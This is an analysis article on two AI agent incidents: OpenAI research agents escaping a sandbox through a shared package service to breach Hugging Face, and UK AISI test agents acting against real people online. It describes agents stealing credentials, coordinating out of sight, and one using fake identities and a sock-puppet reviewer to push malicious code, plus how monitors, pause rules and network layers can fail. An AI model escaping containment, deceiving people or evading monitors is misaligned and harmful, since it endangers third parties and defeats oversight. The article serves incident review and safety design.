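OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, argues that a report under such control should not be called independent. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. A stronger arrangement would give outsiders more access. METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved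 and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In this case, the investigators could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model behind most of the attack, and the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

### Testing safeguards in hindsight

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have recognised the danger. After the incident, it ran Auto-review, the reviewer used in Codex, on a sample of the agents' recorded sessions. In these preliminary tests, Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which examines the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

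Such tests can show that the evidence was there and that a particular check can recognise it. They are useful because a check that missed the recorded attack would probably miss a similar one. But a recording does not change in response to the check. In a live session, an agent that received a refusal would have tried something else, and because hundreds of agents were sharing what they learned, one successful route could have helped them all.

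OpenAI does not report how many actions it tested, how many were missed, or the false-alarm rate. A monitor that flagged every unusual session would also have flagged this one. The designers already knew what to look for, as they did when OpenAI replayed its long-running model's failures. METR's investigation did not cover how well the safeguards worked, so it neither supports nor contradicts OpenAI's claims.

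Auto-review also receives only requests that need extra permissions. The agents had permission to contact the package service they used, so a live reviewer set up the same way might not have received some of the early requests.

The claim about monitoring also depends on someone acting on the alert. OpenAI received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and found administrator-level damage on 5 July, six days before it. These warnings concerned earlier runs, and an alert that quoted an agent's plans might have been more persuasive. Even so, OpenAI had far more than a day's notice that agents were using the package service to get around their limits.

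### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI's remedies address both the shared service and the decision to continue. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate network layers, one at the sandbox and one in the wider group of machines. High-risk work may not reach the internet, directly or through another service, but it may use a store of cached web content when a task needs it.

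The two network layers will be independent only if a single failure cannot open both. On 19 July, agents used stolen cloud credentials to create new public entry points to OpenAI's network. If one administrator account could change both layers, an attacker who stole it could open both, even if they ran different software. OpenAI says it is adding controls to stop sandboxes and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. An outside tester could check whether the layers are independent by taking over one and trying to alter the other.

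For detection, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

Under the pause rule, staff need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June the run continued because they saw no need to stop it. The two periods together still allow an hour of activity, in which an agent taking two actions a second could take 7,200. An hour would have been short enough to interrupt the Hugging Face attack, which developed over days, but it would not prevent harm from a single action.

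The rule also depends on staff who keep taking alerts seriously when most turn out to be false. OpenAI plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. It also plans to define who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. Restart approval matters because the July tests resumed after a partial repair.

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI found that training had rewarded the research model for some of the same behaviour, such as probing its surroundings for unintended tools. The company is therefore changing how it trains and tests models as well as how it contains them.

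### The UK AI Security Institute's test

While OpenAI was still dealing with the aftermath, AISI, a British government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and those based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

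No agent escaped from its sandbox. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' hacking filters. It had not told them to stay away from real targets, because it was not yet clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created false identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone warned that the code was malicious, the agent used a second account to pose as another reviewer and vouch for the code. According to the technical report, which Willison quotes, the agent planned to delay this message "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

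The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm outside contained settings, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were careful.

On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, staff began reviewing the agent's activity, and they soon found the malicious code. They stopped all related tests, and within an hour of the alert had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

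The response was fast, but detection was slow, since the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The alert also depended partly on luck, because the agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, which hosted the project. Over an ordinary connection, its false accounts and misleading messages might have looked like normal web traffic. AISI is now adding monitoring that follows each test as it runs and can block actions outside the test's scope.

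AISI is also adding detailed network limits to these tests, which all its other tests already had, and will require a reason for granting internet access. Willison was surprised that the limits were missing, but not by the attacks, given the open access and disabled filters. AISI admits that it accepted the risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It will also check that tasks have a legitimate solution, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that there was none.

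### Independence, access and the decision to stop

| | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Forbidden, but possible through a shared service | Granted deliberately |
| Sandbox | Agents broke out | Held |
| First security alert | Two weeks before the breach | Three days after unsanctioned activity began |
| Response to that alert | The run continued | All runs ended within an hour |
| Result | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No resulting harm found |

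OpenAI had several barriers, but too many of them depended on the package service. AISI's sandbox protected AISI's own systems as intended, but it could not prevent the harm that the agents attempted, because they could reach their targets without leaving it. A stronger sandbox would have prevented none of the 19 actions, but restricting the agents to a list of approved websites could have prevented many of them.

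Permitted access played a part in both cases. OpenAI's agents had to exploit security flaws to reach the internet, but they built their first message board with a credential that OpenAI had given them. In each case, the people who granted the access meant it for installing software and did not anticipate what else an agent could do with it.

In the British case, the barrier that held was the judgement of the maintainer, who was outside AISI. That judgement was independent because the maintainer did not rely on AISI's settings or share its belief that the agents would stay on task. But AISI had no right to count on it, because the maintainer had never agreed to be part of the test.

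General security monitoring raised the first alert at both organisations, and staff at both traced it to a test. AISI's staff had clearer evidence, an attempt to plant malicious code in a real project, and they ended even the runs that had behaved normally. Ending a test wastes some computing time and causes a delay, so stopping too readily does little harm. It would do more harm if the agent were doing live work, such as running a hospital's appointments.

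Both incidents happened in capability tests that used hard or impossible tasks and removed important safeguards, so the failure rate in AISI's runs, about 8%, does not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary products. Neither incident can show how well the missing filters would have worked. Turning the filters off was reasonable for measuring what the models could do, but the network limits, monitoring and on-call staff then had to handle more, and neither organisation had strengthened them enough to compensate.
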